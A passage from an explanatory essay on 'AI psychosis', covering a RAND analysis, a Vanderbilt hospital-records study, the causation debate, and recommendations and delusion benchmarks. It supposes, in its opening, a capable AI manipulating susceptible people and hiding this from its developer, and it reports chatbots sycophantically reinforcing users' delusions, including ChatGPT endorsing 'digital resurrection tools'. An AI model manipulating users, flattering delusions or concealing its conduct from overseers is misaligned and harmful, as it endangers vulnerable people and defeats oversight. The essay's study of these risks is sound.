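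More capable AI could also ease some of the practical limits. A human team can tailor its approach to only a few people at a time, but a sufficiently capable system might hold tailored conversations with very many, identify which were susceptible and hide this from its developer. The distinction between mass and targeted manipulation would then matter less.

Even with AGI, people would still differ in their susceptibility, and a false belief would not guarantee a particular action. Treyger and her co-authors thought such constraints would limit the effects, and their main concern was again particular individuals and groups. This is the most speculative part of their analysis because it depends on assumptions about a system they could not observe. It is also a joint position, and Treyger does not appear to have published separately on AGI since.

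### Evidence from hospital records

When the RAND team wrote its report, the evidence was mostly individual stories and theory. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* later found only seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual.

In October 2026 Zachary Bergson and colleagues published a more systematic study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, summarised in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, so the researchers searched the centre's records from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT". They kept patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes and judged the chatbot's role, according to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence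 (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*.

This left 73 patients. The raters classified 28 as having AI psychosis, while 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their records contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot.

The 28 cases of AI psychosis came from 215,712 people who had received mental health care at the centre, a rate of 0.013 percent. This supports the expectation of limited scale in the RAND report, but the 215,712 include patients with every kind of mental health problem, whether or not they used chatbots, so the rate among chatbot users with psychosis must be higher. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study, points out that the search also missed anyone whose clinician never asked about chatbots or never wrote down the answer.

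The number of cases also depends heavily on the definition. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, while Lee counted only three in which it was the catalyst for new ones. The hospital therefore had three cases under a strict definition and 28 under a broader one, or 56 including patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it.

Among the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 61 percent were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 percent of those who had delusions about AI without recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, a co-investigator, suggested that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Clinicians may also take fuller histories from new patients and so be more likely to learn of chatbot use, which would exaggerate the difference.

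This complicates the RAND finding that most people affected had earlier mental health problems. Many of the Vanderbilt patients already had symptoms that a chatbot made worse, but had never had a psychotic episode, so a check of their medical records might not have flagged them. For an employer worried about staff in sensitive posts, a clean psychiatric history is therefore less reassuring than the RAND cases might suggest.

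The study covered one medical centre and used a rating system that nobody had clinically validated. The researchers noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The period after the release made up only a little more than half of the time studied, so the increase fits the feedback loop. But chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were probably rising too, and either could have increased the number of recorded cases.

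### Cause or symptom?

A sceptic might reply that chatbots merely reveal an illness that was already developing. The illness may lead someone becoming psychotic to stay up all night talking to a chatbot, and the transcript then makes the chatbot look responsible. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, observe that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. The cases of the 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it are consistent with that view.

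Unlike a film, a chatbot responds to its user. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had no history of psychosis, but she was short of sleep, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. ChatGPT warned her that a "full consciousness download" of her brother was impossible. But after she urged it to use "magical realism energy", it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". ChatGPT encouraged her belief, but the chat log is not enough to establish whether she would have become ill without ChatGPT.

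Treyger and her co-authors wrote that the evidence could not support confident claims about causation. Their definition also includes the amplification of existing delusions, so AIP can be real even if chatbots rarely make a healthy person psychotic. Amplification is enough for the security argument, because an official whose mild suspicions turned into a fixed delusion could be dangerous whatever had started the suspicions. If chatbots never made anyone worse, however, an adversary would have nothing to exploit. Studies that follow users over time could help to separate these possibilities.

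### Recommendations

The RAND authors made seven recommendations, for health care, AI companies and government:

| Who would act | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Mental health and primary care providers | Screen patients for recent or heavy LLM use |
| Mental health providers and other educators | Teach users what LLMs can and cannot do, and how a chatbot and its user can amplify each other's errors |
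| Researchers and those who fund them | Study how common AIP is, who is at risk, how it works and what its long-term effects are |
| AI developers | Measure how far their models reinforce delusions, and publish the results |
| Education, military and veterans' programmes | Train high-value and high-risk groups without a known history of psychosis in digital literacy and "cognitive resilience" |
| Developers, researchers and government | Invest in defensive AGI research that could help detect and counter psychological harm |
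| Government agencies | Include AIP-like attacks in joint exercises that test detection, attribution and response |

The Vanderbilt study strengthens the case for screening. Sheffield also advised psychiatrists to ask patients how and how much they use AI. Asking takes little time, could help the patient and would reduce undercounting in research based on medical records.

Researchers have also begun to build the kind of tests the RAND team wanted from developers. In one experiment covered by the scoping review, Yeung and colleagues tested different chatbots with simulated users who expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it, so a test that uses only blatant statements could miss much of the problem. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses a long scripted conversation in which a user suspects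 that devices are manipulating people, grows isolated and then asks whether the chatbot is a special one that understands. *DelusionEval* (2026) also measures chatbot behaviour linked to delusions. Long conversations test the RAND hypothesis better because it concerns the effects of repeated exchanges.

Resilience training is harder to assess. A lesson on chatbot sycophancy might make a healthy officer more sceptical of flattery, but it may do little for someone who is already losing the ability to weigh evidence. A colleague or doctor who notices the change early would probably help that person more.
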